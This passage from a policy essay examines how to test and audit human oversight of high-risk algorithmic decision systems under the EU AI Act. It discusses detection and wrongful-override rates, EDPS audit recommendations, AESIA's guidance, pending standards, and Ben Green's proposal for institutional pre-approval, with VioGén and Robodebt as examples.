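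Measuring performance avoids this problem because it tests the combined effect of all these conditions, but it is expensive and requires people trained in experimental research. Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that it's unclear how often to repeat a test when the software or staff change. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the checklist's results are unclear. The cost of running an experiment every time could discourage a small company from using AI at all. But they warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify it afterwards as the best one available.

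A test result also has to be adjusted for how often the tool is wrong in normal use. Suppose the officer is tested on 100 wrong and 100 correct rankings, catches 40 of the errors and overturns 5 of the correct rankings. In this test, 40 of the 45 overrides are right. In the earlier example, an officer with the same rates made the results less accurate because only 5% of the tool's recommendations were wrong. An authority should therefore ask for the share of errors caught, the share of correct rankings overturned and the tool's actual error rate, and use them to compare the officer's results with those of the tool alone.

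Where there is no agreed right answer, as with many questions of fairness, someone has to choose a standard for the test and be able to defend it. Experienced recruiters could classify the test files independently, and the employer could exclude the files they disagree on. This would make the test more reliable but leave out some of the hardest decisions.

The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover the operators as well as the technology. Auditors would examine how often operators follow the system, at what point they see its output, whether the interface gives them enough information, and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge the output. For example, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Because of this figure, the EDPS asks whether the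 officers were exercising their own judgement, but it doesn't assume that they weren't.

When there are too many decisions to check each one, organisations can review a sample. The EDPS warns that this review usually happens after decisions have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may not be corrected. It recommends sampling across different groups and checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

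AESIA's guide is more practical than the AI Act but still relies heavily on documents. It lists 32 items of documentation that providers and deployers can prepare. For the forced-error mode, it lists a manual describing the function. It doesn't list a record of how many errors people caught, although it says elsewhere that organisations should analyse people's responses. A hospital group could therefore produce the manual even if its officer had missed every planted error.

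The guide also usually recommends that a person validate every action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. This gives someone the chance to stop each wrong decision, but it requires the kind of repetitive approval that made Anthropic's testers less watchful. AESIA would have the system log both its proposal and the person's final decision, but these logs alone show only how often people override the system.

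#### Unfinished standards

Official standards could settle some of these questions. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets a requirement if it follows a harmonised standard covering that requirement and the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The planned European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. AESIA described it as still under development in December 2025.

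Langer and colleagues also list ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight that was a committee draft in spring 2025. An international standard can guide companies, but those that follow it are not legally presumed to comply with the AI Act unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard. AESIA's guide is not binding either.

The content of the European standard matters more than its completion date. If it requires only training records and a stop button, it will legally protect arrangements that may not catch errors. The EDPS calls for standardised measures of how well human oversight detects and corrects harmful outcomes. A practical start would be to require providers to report detection and wrongful-override rates and the caseload under which they measured them.

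### Green's alternative

Better tests might show that people cannot oversee a particular system well enough. Green argues that policymakers should check this before allowing the system to be used. After surveying 41 policies on government algorithms, he concluded that requirements for human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, even if that person rarely corrects anything. The system then stays in use because the safeguard seems to have dealt with its faults.

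Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, the Australian government compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the figures differed. According to the EDPS, employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because managers prioritised volume. Reviewing each notice more carefully would have spared some people, but someone needed to challenge the scheme's method and targets.

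Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and decide whether to approve the system. For a scheme like Robodebt, the agency would have had to defend its method and show that its employees could detect wrong debts before sending notices.

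The proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system and controls the working conditions. The EDPS similarly recommends public evaluation and approval before use, and says authorities should ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on people to correct them afterwards. Johann Laux's related proposal, which the EDPS summarises, would build distrust of overseers into institutions. For example, organisations would rotate overseers, have several people decide together, and publish the results of their oversight tests.

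Prior approval also has weaknesses. A trial before launch can't reproduce years of routine work, so organisations would have to repeat the trial while the system is in use. A public body may also approve a harmful system because it is popular or saves money. Green's plan concerns government, but many high-risk systems belong to private employers and banks, whose staff and customers have no vote on which systems these firms buy.

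Another reason to keep individual review, even if it catches few errors, is that it can serve dignity and the right to contest a decision, which an error rate does not measure. A system can pass every test and still be wrong about the Polish-speaking bookkeeper, whose job titles it does not recognise. A public hearing on the system's average accuracy gives her no chance to explain them. A reviewer who listens to her, considers what she says and has the power to change the result treats her as a person with her own circumstances.

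This reply is a strong argument for giving every applicant access to a reviewer who will consider their case properly, but a much weaker one for having an officer click through all 300 rankings, which involves no listening. An agency could follow Green's approach by proving that its system and its overseers work, and still offer a personal review to anyone who asks. Reviews on request would miss people who don't know that something went wrong or are afraid to complain, so the agency would also have to tell applicants how the decision was made and check a sample of uncontested cases.
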